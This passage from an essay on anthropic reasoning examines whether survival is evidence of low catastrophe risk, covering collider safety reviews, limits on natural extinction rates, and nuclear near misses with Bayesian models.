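Turchin's own toy example shows the missing point, that survival is itself evidence of a lower risk. If a hidden process sterilises Earth-like planets with a half-life of 100 million years, a planet has about one chance in 35 trillion of lasting 4.5 billion years. With a half-life of 200 million years, the chance is about one in 6 million. Survival therefore favours the longer half-life by about 6 million to 1. (Turchin gives 500 million, which seems to be a slip.) He treats this as an objection that depends on SIA, but SSA gives the same odds for a single planet, so even someone who rejects SIA cannot simply assume that we have been extraordinarily lucky.

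Turchin's better reply is that dangerous planets may be far more numerous to begin with. If 10,000 planets each have a 1% chance of survival and 10 others are perfectly safe, about 100 dangerous planets and all 10 safe ones will survive. The arithmetic is correct and fully accounts for the effect of survival, which reduces the odds of being on a dangerous planet from 1,000:1 to 10:1. But the result depends entirely on the starting numbers. Turchin admits there are no data on these, though he cites a computer model by Toby Tyrrell in which chance played a large part in whether Earth-like planets stayed habitable. He also argues that some hazards may come with habitability, since impacts probably formed the Moon and may have brought the Earth its water. Even if every habitable planet needs some impacts, survival could still favour planets with fewer of them.

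None of this justifies dividing the tipping point by ten. The Earth has been 15°C warmer without a runaway, and an observer on Mars could learn this from the same rocks. Turchin replies that a rapid warming 55 million years ago might have had a 99% chance of running away, and that we could only have observed an outcome without a runaway. But if someone starts by giving equal weight to a 99% chance and a 1% chance of a runaway, the Earth's recovery favours the 1% chance by 99 to 1.

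His argument that conditions have changed is stronger. The Sun is brighter than it was in the distant past, frozen deposits may hold ten times as much methane as they did 55 million years ago, and carbon dioxide is rising unusually fast. If these differences matter, the tipping point could be lower today than it was then. Climate scientists can investigate that possibility directly, and it would deserve the same attention even if a runaway greenhouse were certain to leave survivors.

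## Limits drawn from the age of planets and of the human species

Craters are evidence of past impacts, but for some dangers the only evidence is the length of time that has passed without a catastrophe. Long before anyone wrote about an anthropic shadow, particle physicists were using this kind of evidence to argue that their experiments were safe.

### Cosmic rays as a safety test

In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked whether a particle accelerator could destroy the world by disturbing empty space. Empty space, which physicists call the vacuum, may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent collision might create a bubble of the lower-energy state, which would spread at close to the speed of light and alter the particles that make up all known matter.

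In *Vacuum Stability*, Hut recounts why they concluded that nobody need worry. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, hit the upper atmosphere with collision energies of up to about 1,000 trillion electronvolts. The Large Hadron Collider, which CERN built later, has a design energy of 14 trillion. Pairs of cosmic rays that collide in open space can reach 100 million trillion. Plenty of these collisions have happened within our past light cone, the region of space and time from which something travelling at the speed of light could have reached us, so a bubble from any of them would have arrived by now.

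Before Brookhaven National Laboratory started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), its director commissioned a review of the dangers. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues used Hut and Rees's estimate of about 10^47 comparable collisions in our past light cone. They expected RHIC to produce 2 × 10^11 collisions in its ten-year life, and divided this by the number of past collisions to get an upper limit of 2 × 10^−36 on the chance that the machine would trigger a vacuum transition.

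They also considered strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks in ordinary nuclei. In the worst case, a strangelet would convert the nuclei it touched until the whole Earth had turned into strange matter. The evidence against this came from the Moon, which has iron on its surface and no atmosphere to shield it. Iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei there about 10^28 times without turning the Moon into strange matter.

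Cosmic-ray collisions on the Moon differ from those in a collider. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon drives the debris forward at great speed, so a strangelet might break up in the rock before it slowed down enough to do harm. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and the debris can be almost at rest. The physicists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz addressed this difference by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, where any slow strangelets produced would eventually end up inside new stars and make them explode. From the number of stellar explosions that astronomers see, they put the risk from RHIC below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that this limit would fail if strangelets lasted long enough to destroy the Earth but decayed before they could reach a star. They relied mainly on the physics, which makes dangerous strangelets very unlikely.

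Such limits are easy to misread. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects that the first version of the Brookhaven review described the limit from stars as 10^8 times lower than safety required. This description implies that a limit 10^8 times higher would have been safe enough, but that limit would have allowed a 20% chance of destroying the Earth in each year of operation.

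*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) repeats the argument on a larger scale. It estimates that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth, a billion on the Sun and 10^31 across the visible Universe. Fast microscopic black holes might pass straight through the Earth, so for these the review relies on white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. The trapped black holes would then consume these stars long before they reached the ages astronomers observe.

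### Which survivors count

The selection objection applies to only some of this evidence. We could have seen the Moon turn into strange matter or noticed that there were no old white dwarfs, but nobody would have survived to observe the destruction of the Earth or the vacuum. Ellis and colleagues nevertheless cite the Earth's survival, and they infer from the Universe's continued existence that cosmic rays don't produce vacuum bubbles.

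Three years earlier, *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* had objected to this kind of inference. Tegmark and Bostrom wrote that our survival doesn't even seem to rule out a universe in which vacuum decay sterilises the average neighbourhood every 10,000 years. That example is too strong, even for someone who accepts SSA, because the chance of a neighbourhood lasting 4 billion years at that rate is about one in 10^174,000, and the visible Universe has only roughly 10^22 stars. Such a universe would almost certainly have no survivors unless it were vastly larger than the part we can see.

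Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the episode against the LHC's safety case. A safety report gives the chance of disaster if its argument is sound, so the full chance is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed).

If the report's own figure is one in a billion, the second term can easily be larger. Ord and colleagues regard the neglect of selection as a demonstrated flaw in the RHIC safety case, on which the collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the gap. Given that precedent, Ord and colleagues thought it very bold to put the chance of a serious flaw in the LHC argument much below one in 1,000. Even if that chance were only one in 10,000 and society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% with 6.5 billion people alive, and they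 saw no argument that it was.

The flaw was narrower than this makes it sound, since much of the evidence came from the Moon and distant stars. It affected the argument about the vacuum most. If survival is ordinary evidence, there was no flaw there either, and the mistake lay with the people who reported one. (That would still be a case of experts getting a safety argument wrong, which is what Ord and colleagues warn about.)

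### What a late planet shows

Tegmark and Bostrom wanted a limit that would hold even if our own survival were not evidence of safety. They began with objects whose destruction would have left us alive. If a planet in our solar system had collapsed into a black hole or a lump of strange matter, its gravity would still pull on its neighbours, and astronomers would have noticed. None has collapsed in 4.6 billion years.

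If a collapsing planet threw out particles that went on to destroy the Earth, every survivor would find the neighbouring planets intact, so their survival would not show that such collapses are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom reduce this problem by also considering planets around other stars, which astronomers have seen crossing in front of their suns, and stars more than 10 billion years old, which would capture such particles more easily than planets do. A chain reaction that spread more slowly than light would also leave dark spheres in the sky, which we could see before the reaction reached us.

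None of this applies to vacuum decay, because its bubble travels at the speed of light and would destroy us the moment we could see it. They instead used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

Suppose vacuum decay destroys regions of space at a constant rate, with a typical time τ between catastrophes. A planet that forms at time t after the Big Bang will have observers only if its region lasts until t and then for as long as observers take to evolve. The chance of lasting until t is e^(−t/τ). The wait for observers adds a second factor, but this is the same on average for early and late planets, so it drops out of the comparison. Among planets with observers, the share that formed at time t is therefore proportional to

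(rate of planet formation at t) × e^(−t/τ).

If τ is short, nearly all observers should live on planets that formed early. For example, suppose equal numbers of planets formed 5 billion and 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. With a τ of 1 billion years, observed planets from the earlier group would outnumber those from the later group by 60 to 1. With a τ of 10 billion years, the ratio would be only 1.5 to 1.

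Tegmark and Bostrom took the formation rates from a model of habitable planets over the history of the Universe. They asked how short τ could be before a planet forming as late as ours became too improbable. They found that τ is above 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, above 1.6 billion at 99% and above 1.1 billion at 99.9%. The model's assumptions could easily shift its results by 20%, but that hardly matters for a danger on this scale.

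The limit also applies to accelerators, provided that nature produces the same collisions more often than we do. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Brookhaven review's estimate that nature produces them at least 1,000 times as often. At that ratio, a natural rate of one catastrophe per billion years implies at most a 10^−12 chance per year of one from accelerators.

This limit is far weaker than the Brookhaven limit of 2 × 10^−36, and almost all of the difference comes from the cautious factor of 1,000, not from selection. If there have been 10^47 natural collisions in our past light cone, they have occurred at more than 10^26 times RHIC's rate. With that factor in place of 1,000, the limit of one catastrophe per billion years would put the risk of a vacuum transition at about 3 × 10^−36 a year.

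### Two hundred thousand years of *Homo sapiens*

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply the survival formula to our species. They use the length of time that humans have lasted, which covers all natural causes of extinction at once, including unknown ones. Listing natural hazards and adding up their risks might leave out something nobody has thought of.

Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the annual rate of extinction is μ, the likelihood of that record is e^(−200,000μ). The paper compares this with the likelihood under a very low baseline rate of 1 in 100 million per year. The table gives the annual rates at which the record is ten times and a million times less likely than at the baseline.

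| Start of the record | Length in years | Ten times less likely | A million times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

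Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the annual risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The surgeons' rule of 3/n gives a similar figure, 1 in 67,000. These limits come from comparing likelihoods, so someone who started out convinced that the risk was high could still end up with an estimate above them.

The last row needs more caution than the others because a genus can survive while its species die out, as most species of *Homo* have. The genus has survived for two million years, which is good evidence about our line of descent but weaker evidence about how long any one species is likely to last.

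The fossil record of other species is a check that depends much less on our survival, since humans could exist whether or not a given species of antelope died out. The highest estimate that the paper cites for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or a yearly chance of about 1 in 560,000 for each species. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correction for gaps in the fossil record. Both figures are consistent with the limits for modern humans. The mammal figure is a slightly higher risk than the 1 in 870,000 in the last row, which is another reason not to rely on that row.

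The paper also compares the limits with the frequency of particular disasters. There have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million years. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across strike Earth about once every 6 million years. Only supereruptions, at one every 17,000 years, are frequent enough to conflict with the limit of 1 in 87,000, and only if more than about one in five would wipe us out.

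### If observers take time to appear

A species can't date its own fossils as soon as it evolves, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that only a species that had already survived a long time might be able to study its record. They added a second event to the model, the point at which humans become able to investigate their own past, and calculated the likelihood of the 200,000-year record given that the species reaches this point before it dies out. They note that the correction has nothing to do with consciousness, and that a machine would need it too if its ability to estimate the extinction rate depended on that rate.

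In the simplest version, the ability arises by chance at a constant rate. If it usually arises quickly, the correction is negligible. If it usually takes vastly longer than 200,000 years, the likelihood approaches

e^(−μt) × (1 + μt),

where t is the length of the record. The limit of 1 in 14,000 then weakens to 1 in 12,000, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 to roughly 1 in 50,000. However slow the process is, the correction never gets any larger than this.

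Our long record of survival is evidence against a high catastrophe rate, because if the rate were high, any observers would probably have appeared early. Suppose species typically last 1,000 years and observers typically take a million years to appear. The rare species that produced observers would do so after about 1,000 years on average, because few species last much longer. Those observers would look back on a much shorter record than ours.

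The correction is large only if observers cannot appear early. In the extreme case, observers need a fixed time T to appear, and the likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t − T)). If T equals t, here 200,000 years, the likelihood is 1 for every value of μ, so the record provides no evidence about μ.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this version implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species has about one chance in 500 million of lasting 200,000 years. (The paper gives one in 200 million.) Anyone who accepts that this happened should ask why an equally improbable event could not have produced observers early instead. They also try a model in which observers require 16 separate steps. This can make a 200,000-year record typical even when extinction is frequent, but it then puts the chance of observers within the first 10,000 years at less than one in a trillion, which seems far too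 confident.

Their evidence for variable timing is that artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa by 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This shows that the timing could differ by more than 100,000 years between populations. But even the African finds come at least 36,000 years after the first modern humans, so the evidence doesn't show that such behaviour could have appeared within 10,000 years of them.

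### Treating the observers as evidence

Thomas thinks neither paper needed its correction. Both take the existence of observers as given and use only the remaining facts as evidence. But the existence of observers is itself evidence, because a species that dies out quickly is less likely to produce any.

For *Homo sapiens*, the full evidence is that the species has lasted 200,000 years and that observers appeared at some point during that time. Its likelihood is

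e^(−μt) × (chance that observers appear within t years, if the species lasts that long).

The second factor doesn't depend on μ, so it doesn't affect the comparison between high and low rates. All four versions of the model therefore give the same limits as the simple formula. In the version with a fixed wait of 200,000 years, the corrected likelihood is the same for an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 as for one of 1 in a million. Thomas's likelihood favours the lower risk by about 400 million to 1, because a species would have an 82% chance of surviving that long at the lower risk and almost no chance at the higher one.

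Thomas's simplification requires that the hazards that might kill a species do not affect how soon it develops observers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also assume this. If frequent disasters sped up or slowed the evolution of intelligence, the date at which observers appeared would give some information about μ.

Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation changes in the same way. They used the late formation of the Earth but left out our region's survival for 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. Including that survival makes the likelihood proportional to e^(−13.7/τ), with τ in billions of years. Setting this equal to 5%, 1% and 0.1% gives lower limits on τ of about 4.5, 3 and 2 billion years, compared with their 2.5, 1.6 and 1.1 billion. Their precaution against selection therefore weakened the limit by less than a factor of two.

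No one Thomas criticises seems to have replied in print, but Tegmark and Bostrom could give a better reply than Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. The rate of vacuum decay would follow from the laws of physics and be the same everywhere. Under SSA, the anthropic shadow can still affect uncertainty about such a rate if the Universe is large enough.

Under the full indexical conditioning of Brewer and colleagues, Thomas's factor of e^(−13.7/τ) largely cancels, because frequent decay also leaves fewer other observers to draw from at random. The remaining question is whether their reasoner, Alice, lives unusually late compared with other observers. Tegmark and Bostrom asked nearly the same question, but they used only the date of her planet, while the full calculation would also use the time her species took to evolve. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore neglected evidence under SIA or Thomas's own principle,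 but not under full indexical conditioning.

The same reply barely applies to the human species, because its extinction rate depends on its own biology, its geographic range and the hazards of one planet. Even under SSA, the species' survival is ordinary evidence about such local risks.

### From past rates to future ones

For vacuum decay, assuming a constant rate matters much more than selection. Like Hut and Rees, *Surviving in a Metastable de Sitter Space-Time* (2015) assumes that we have not been extremely lucky to last this long. If the decay rate were constant, this would suggest a typical time to decay of at least about the present age of the Universe. But the paper calculates that the rate in the far future, when dark energy dominates the expansion completely, will be about 56 times the past average, which reduces the lower limit for that era to only about 240 million years.

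The rate rises because a bubble can reach us from anywhere in our past light cone, which grows as the Universe ages. Tegmark and Bostrom credit the astronomer Jordi Miralda-Escudé with pointing out that, for most of cosmic history, the light cone's spacetime volume has grown as the fourth power of time. Doubling the Universe's age therefore gives a fatal bubble sixteen times as many opportunities to form. Most of our exposure is recent, so a simple average over the past understates the danger per year from now on, though that danger is still far too small to matter in any human lifetime.

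The limits for the human species have a similar weakness on a much shorter time scale. They apply only to hazards that have stayed constant or declined since our ancestors faced them. Where people have made a natural hazard worse, the old limit can still be used to calculate how much worse it would have to be to reach a given level of risk. For natural diseases to now have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction, modern conditions such as air travel must have multiplied the risk by at least 14. With the limit from the whole genus, the minimum factor would be 870.

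Neither paper offers such a limit for dangers that arise only from human activity. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude nuclear war, engineered microorganisms and nanotechnology. Particle accelerators are an exception only because cosmic rays were already causing similar collisions in nature. Nuclear arsenals have no natural equivalent, so their record begins in 1945.

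## Nuclear close calls and disasters that leave survivors

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. As the example of 62 clean years showed, a record this short can lower a risk estimate only modestly. The nuclear record also includes near misses, events that could have become a catastrophe but did not. A near miss can look like bad news because it shows how a war might start, or like good news because somebody stopped it. Nuclear war also differs from the hazards in the original shadow argument because it would probably leave many people alive.

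### Three close calls

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft were pursuing the Soviet submarine B-59, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In recollections assembled by the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute, Soviet submariners describe what happened when it surfaced that night to charge its batteries. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed the conning tower, saw searchlights, low-flying planes and cannon fire, and thought that war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking and called the captain back, and nobody passed the order to the officer in charge of the torpedo.

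In Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Vadim Orlov, another officer on board, gave a different account. He said Savitsky lost his temper before the submarine surfaced, then regained his composure, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. In his only known public talk on the subject, Arkhipov hardly mentioned nuclear weapons. According to another account, the crew never came close to firing.

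On 9 November 1979, a software simulation of a Soviet attack appeared on the live warning displays at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. National Security Archive documents show that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. According to the Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. In June 1980, a NORAD computer began putting twos in place of zeros in its routine messages, so it reported 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, but the warning sensors showed no missiles and commanders stopped the alert.

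In a well-known story, an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with a call to tell him that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Sources disagree on the date of the call, which is November 1979 in the Archive's 2012 account and 3 June 1980 in Kimball (2019).

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* explains that he distrusted the satellites and reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar also showed nothing unusual. The satellites had picked up sunlight glinting off clouds, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*.

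The list of such events is still growing. The B-59 commanders kept their story quiet for almost 40 years. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* came out only in 2022, and it describes a false report in October 1979 of a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Lesser alarms were routine, and Vice cites figures of 43 to 255 false alarms a year between 1977 and 1983. The number of near misses therefore depends on what qualifies, and could be three or well over a thousand.

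### From incidents to probabilities

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, compiled 60 historical incidents, one of which is the Second World War itself. They sorted them into 14 scenarios on two main branches. On one branch, a state knows that it is not under nuclear attack and strikes first anyway, perhaps during a conventional war. On the other, a state wrongly believes that it is already under attack and launches what it takes to be retaliation. The annual rate of nuclear war is the sum of two products:

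The combined rate of nuclear first strikes resulting from threats and launches resulting from false beliefs is (rate of threats × chance that a threat leads to a first strike) + (rate of false beliefs × chance that a false belief leads to a launch).

History gives some guide to how often incidents occur, but the chances that they escalate are much harder to estimate. Baum and colleagues give no probabilities because they think any figures would involve considerable guesswork. Experts who have studied the same incidents disagree about how close those incidents came to war. Some think many came very close, while the historian Bruno Tertrais thinks none has since 1945.

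An earlier estimate by Martin Hellman shows how much depends on this. He put the rate of events that could trigger a crisis like the Cuban one at 0.06 a year, based on only three events, and judged that a third of them would grow into such a crisis. He had no record from which to estimate the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, or the chance that this leads to full-scale war, so he let each range from 10% to 50%. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of full-scale war between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, and this 25-fold range comes entirely from the two unobserved steps. CRASSH's *Less Hollywood More Car Crash* reports another estimate, for war between the United States and Russia, that goes as high as 7% a year.

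Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, does estimate past risk numerically. For the Cuban crisis, he starts with a 21.3% probability of war, which he gets by averaging President Kennedy's reported odds, between one in three and even, with the 1% given by Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy. He assumes that war would have required a major military provocation, such as an American invasion of Cuba, and that half of such provocations would have led to nuclear war. There was no provocation and no war, so Bayes' rule lowers the probability to 11.5%.

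Lundgren weights each false alarm or accident by how easily people might have mistaken it for an attack, and the weights add up to 100 units. He begins with a beta distribution whose mean is a 10% chance of a mistake per unit. After one mistake in 100 units, the mean falls to 1.5/105, or 1.4%. He combines this with his guesses about what leaders would do after a mistake, and estimates a 34.9% chance of accidental nuclear war during the Cold War.

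The single mistake is the Petrov incident. Petrov correctly reported that the alarm was false, but Lundgren counts the incident as a mistake because Petrov had no technical proof and, under the normal procedures, should have reported an attack. Someone could just as reasonably count it as a safeguard that worked, since the Soviet system had a person in Petrov's position and radar to check the satellites against. If Lundgren leaves the incident out, the chance of a mistake per unit falls to 0.5%, and the estimated chance of accidental war falls by more than half, to 14.6%.

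Lundgren estimates a 44.3% chance that a rerun of the Cold War would have ended in nuclear war through a crisis or accident, equivalent to 1.3% a year over 44 years. The estimate rises to 60.9%, or 2.1% a year, when he adds the risk from a large conventional war and allows for crises happening at worse times than they did. He puts the risk from the Cuban missile crisis at 14.1%, but at 36.9% for a similar crisis after 1976, when both sides were under pressure to launch on warning. These estimates include our survival as evidence, and they are of little use for judging the risk today.

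The figures are also very sensitive to the assumptions behind them. When Lundgren halves or doubles each of his seven main assumptions in the optimistic direction, his estimate falls from 44.3% to 7.3%. When he does the same in the pessimistic direction, it rises to 91.2%. He says that such ranges don't entitle anyone to pick the number they like. That is fair, but an estimate this sensitive mainly reflects the judgements that went into it.

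More recent estimates come from surveys. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts and 41 forecasters with strong track records how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median forecaster 1%, or about 0.26% and 0.05% a year. Both are well below Lundgren's rates, though they concern the future and leave out smaller nuclear wars. Experts were more pessimistic in 2005, when the median answer in a survey of 79 specialists was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred in that period.

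### What near misses add to a clean record

The many-period model that Ćirković and colleagues used for eruptions also works for near misses. P is again the chance of a potentially lethal event in one period, such as a false alarm that reaches senior commanders. Lethality here is the chance that such an event leads to nuclear war, whether or not anyone survives the war. Suppose there have been N periods without a war, k of which contained an event that people managed to stop.

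With a uniform prior on P, the posterior mean is (k + 1)/(N + 2), as before. With a uniform prior on lethality, k events that did not lead to war give a posterior proportional to (1 − lethality)^k, whose mean is 1/(k + 2). The evidence about P and the evidence about lethality separate, so the expected chance of a lethal event in the next period is the product of the two means:

(k + 1) / ((N + 2)(k + 2)).

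The table uses N = 100. Its last column shows the result for someone who already knows that exactly one event in ten leads to war.

| Near misses, k | Estimate of P | Estimate of lethality | Chance of a lethal event next period | The same if lethality is known to be 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98% | 50% | 0.49% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.96% | 33.3% | 0.65% | 0.20% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 14.3% | 0.84% | 0.59% |
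| 20 | 20.6% | 4.5% | 0.94% | 2.06% |

Each near miss raises the estimate, but by less than the one before. It shows that dangerous events are more common than we thought, but also that they are less likely to end in war. However many near misses there have been, the estimate can never exceed 1/(N + 2), which is 0.98% here, because 100 periods passed without a war. If wars happened much more often than once in 100 periods, we would probably have seen one.

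The comparison with k = 0 can mislead, because a record with no near misses is reassuring. Someone who knows that there was no war in 100 periods, but not how many near misses there were, should average over every possible k. With the same priors, their estimate is 0.79%. It falls to 0.49% if they then learn that there were no near misses, and rises only if they learn that there were four or more.

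How much near misses raise the estimate depends mostly on the prior for lethality. A uniform prior assumes that a 90% chance of a false alarm starting a war is as plausible as a 10% chance. Someone who thinks most alarms are fairly harmless might instead adopt a Beta(1, 9) prior, which has a mean of 10%. Their estimate rises from 0.10% with no near misses to 0.69% with 20, a sevenfold increase instead of a twofold one. The increase is larger because their estimate starts much further below the ceiling, which is still 0.98%.

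The ceiling disappears if lethality is known in advance, because we then learn nothing about the next event from surviving one. This is how near misses can lead to very high estimates. If every close call since 1945 had a lethality of 50%, each new one found in the archives would substantially raise the estimated risk. But the same assumption makes our survival very unlikely. The chance of surviving 20 such events is about one in a million, so someone who finds 20 of them should reject the 50% figure.

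If P is known and lethality is not, near misses lower the estimated risk. Suppose we already knew that the warning systems produced about 100 minor alarms a year. A decade without a war would then mostly be evidence about how people respond to such alarms, and it would show that they almost never launch missiles.

The formula also makes two doubtful assumptions, that all events are equally dangerous and that the danger doesn't change over time. A faulty chip in peacetime is much less likely to start a war than a panicking captain in the middle of a crisis, so surviving a thousand routine alarms is little evidence that we would survive another Cuban missile crisis. People also learn from false alarms. NORAD sent up fighters during the one in November 1979, but not when false alarms returned in June 1980. A more detailed method, precursor analysis, assigns each incident its own probability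 of having escalated.

People often notice that a near miss ended safely and overlook how close it came to disaster. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission that had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. The manager's decisions were the same in each case, and participants rated the lucky manager much as they rated the successful one. In another experiment, participants directed a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive on in bad weather. Those who knew of earlier lucky escapes were more willing to take the risk, even though the stated odds of damage had not changed and the escapes should have made no difference.

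In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people become bolder after a near miss if they see it as a disaster avoided, and more careful if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. The experts and forecasters whom Williams and colleagues surveyed seem to do neither, since the median participant would not change their forecast even after an accidental nuclear detonation. This may be less complacent than it sounds, because after 20 near misses, a twenty-first raises the formula's estimate only from 0.936% to 0.938%.

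### When a war would leave survivors

Lundgren treats the absence of nuclear war as ordinary evidence. Baum and colleagues, citing Ćirković and colleagues, argue that we need to correct for the fact that most people now alive might not be here if a large war had happened. They think the true rate of nuclear war is therefore probably higher than the record suggests.

Suppose that there are many worlds like ours, that each had a chance w of nuclear war by now, and that a war leaves a fraction s of the people who would otherwise be alive. The view most favourable to a shadow is to reason as if you were drawn at random from everyone alive today in all these worlds. Your chance of finding no war in your past is then

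(1 − w) / ((1 − w) + ws).

This model replaces the chance that anyone survives in the eruption model with the share of people who survive. The table compares a dangerous history, where w is 50%, with a safer one, where w is 10%. The middle rows use death tolls that Lundgren considers for the Cold War, either 300 million of the world's roughly 3.9 billion people or 80% of humanity after a nuclear winter.

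| Share of people left, s | Chance of finding no war if w = 50% | Chance of finding no war if w = 10% | Odds in favour of the safer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 1.80 to 1 |
| 0.92 | 52% | 91% | 1.74 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 98% | 1.17 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 99% | 1.09 to 1 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |

On the ordinary Bayesian view, the odds are 1.80 to 1 in every row. On the view most favourable to a shadow, the effect grows with the war's death toll. It is slight if the war kills 300 million people, removes most of the evidence if it kills nine people in ten, and is complete only if it kills everybody.

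Partial selection can make a peaceful past at most 1/s times as probable as it would otherwise be, where s is the fraction of people who survive a war. If a tenth survive, selection can raise a probability of one in 1,000 to at most about one in 100. Suppose the close calls since 1945 amounted to ten fair coin tosses between war and peace. Only one world in 1,024 would have escaped war, and even after nine tenths of the people in the other worlds had died, about 99% of everyone alive would be living after a nuclear war. They would know of the war from history books and ruined cities. We find no such war in our own past, which is strong evidence against the ten coin tosses even for someone who accepts the anthropic shadow.

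The value of s is uncertain, and it depends on which people one counts. A war would hit large cities and their universities hardest, so s is smaller if one counts only academics than if one counts farmers. Some people accept that a family from Washington has therefore learned less from the long peace than a family from New Zealand, although both can read the same history. This is the familiar problem of choosing a reference class, and for nuclear war the choice determines how much of the evidence from the long peace remains.

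### Does surviving the Cold War show anything?

Writers on existential risk sometimes claim much more than this formula allows. They say that we learn almost nothing from having survived, because the world would look the same to us whether humanity's odds of survival had been one in 100 or one in a trillion. Similarly, Vice quotes Baum as writing that the absence of nuclear war does not prove that deterrence works, "but rather that we have been lucky".

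Armstrong, in *Anthropics made easy?*, put the question to seven people at or around a conference of effective altruists: is the fact that we survived the Cold War evidence that it was less dangerous? Five of them got it wrong, in his view, and he admits that he had done so himself until a few months before. His answer is yes. He thinks that a true statement leads people astray. If we are having this conversation, humanity survived, however dangerous the Cold War was. In symbols,

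P(survival | conversation, safe) = P(survival | conversation, dangerous) = 1.

But this gives the probability of survival, and the question is how probable it is that the Cold War was safe. Survival raises that probability by Bayes' rule, because a safe Cold War is by definition one that people were more likely to survive.

A reader of Armstrong's post explained that the other answer is tempting because somebody who already knows they survived learns nothing from hearing it again. They learn nothing only because they should have taken their survival into account the first time.

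Armstrong has since marked the rest of the post, a general theory of anthropic probability, as obsolete. The argument about the Cold War doesn't depend on that theory, but it does require counting survival as evidence. Someone who uses a narrow reference class and assumes many worlds can refuse to do this when a catastrophe would leave nobody alive, but even they can't defend the claim about luck for nuclear war. If a war would have left one person in ten alive, the formula for partial selection shows that avoiding it still favours a one-in-100 chance of avoidance over a one-in-a-trillion chance by about 9 billion to 1, compared with 10 billion to 1 under ordinary updating.

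Baum is right that the peaceful record doesn't prove deterrence works, since peace is possible even if deterrence is useless. But the record doesn't prove that we were lucky either. We should expect a long peace if deterrence and careful officers make war unlikely, but it would be surprising otherwise.

### The collider that keeps breaking down

A puzzle about particle colliders seems to show that near misses can be evidence for an anthropic shadow. Suppose engineers repeatedly try to start a collider that some people fear will destroy the world, and each time something trivial stops it, such as a blown fuse or a leaking magnet. After enough of these accidents, one might suspect that the collider is deadly, and that we see only breakdowns because nobody survives in the worlds where it started.

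Suppose each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of breaking down, whether or not the machine is deadly, and that five attempts are made in each of a million worlds where it is harmless and a million where it is deadly. Ten worlds in each group see five breakdowns. In the other 999,990 harmless worlds the machine runs at least once, and the other deadly worlds are destroyed. Someone who has seen five breakdowns could be in any of these twenty worlds, so the odds between harmless and deadly are unchanged. The breakdowns are evidence of danger only for someone who takes survival for granted, because five breakdowns are then certain in the deadly worlds but have only a one in 100,000 chance in the harmless ones.

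The machine is a difficult case for critics of the anthropic shadow, because the danger would come from laws of physics that all worlds share. As with vacuum decay, someone who accepts SSA, believes in many worlds and counts only survivors can still conclude that the machine is deadly.

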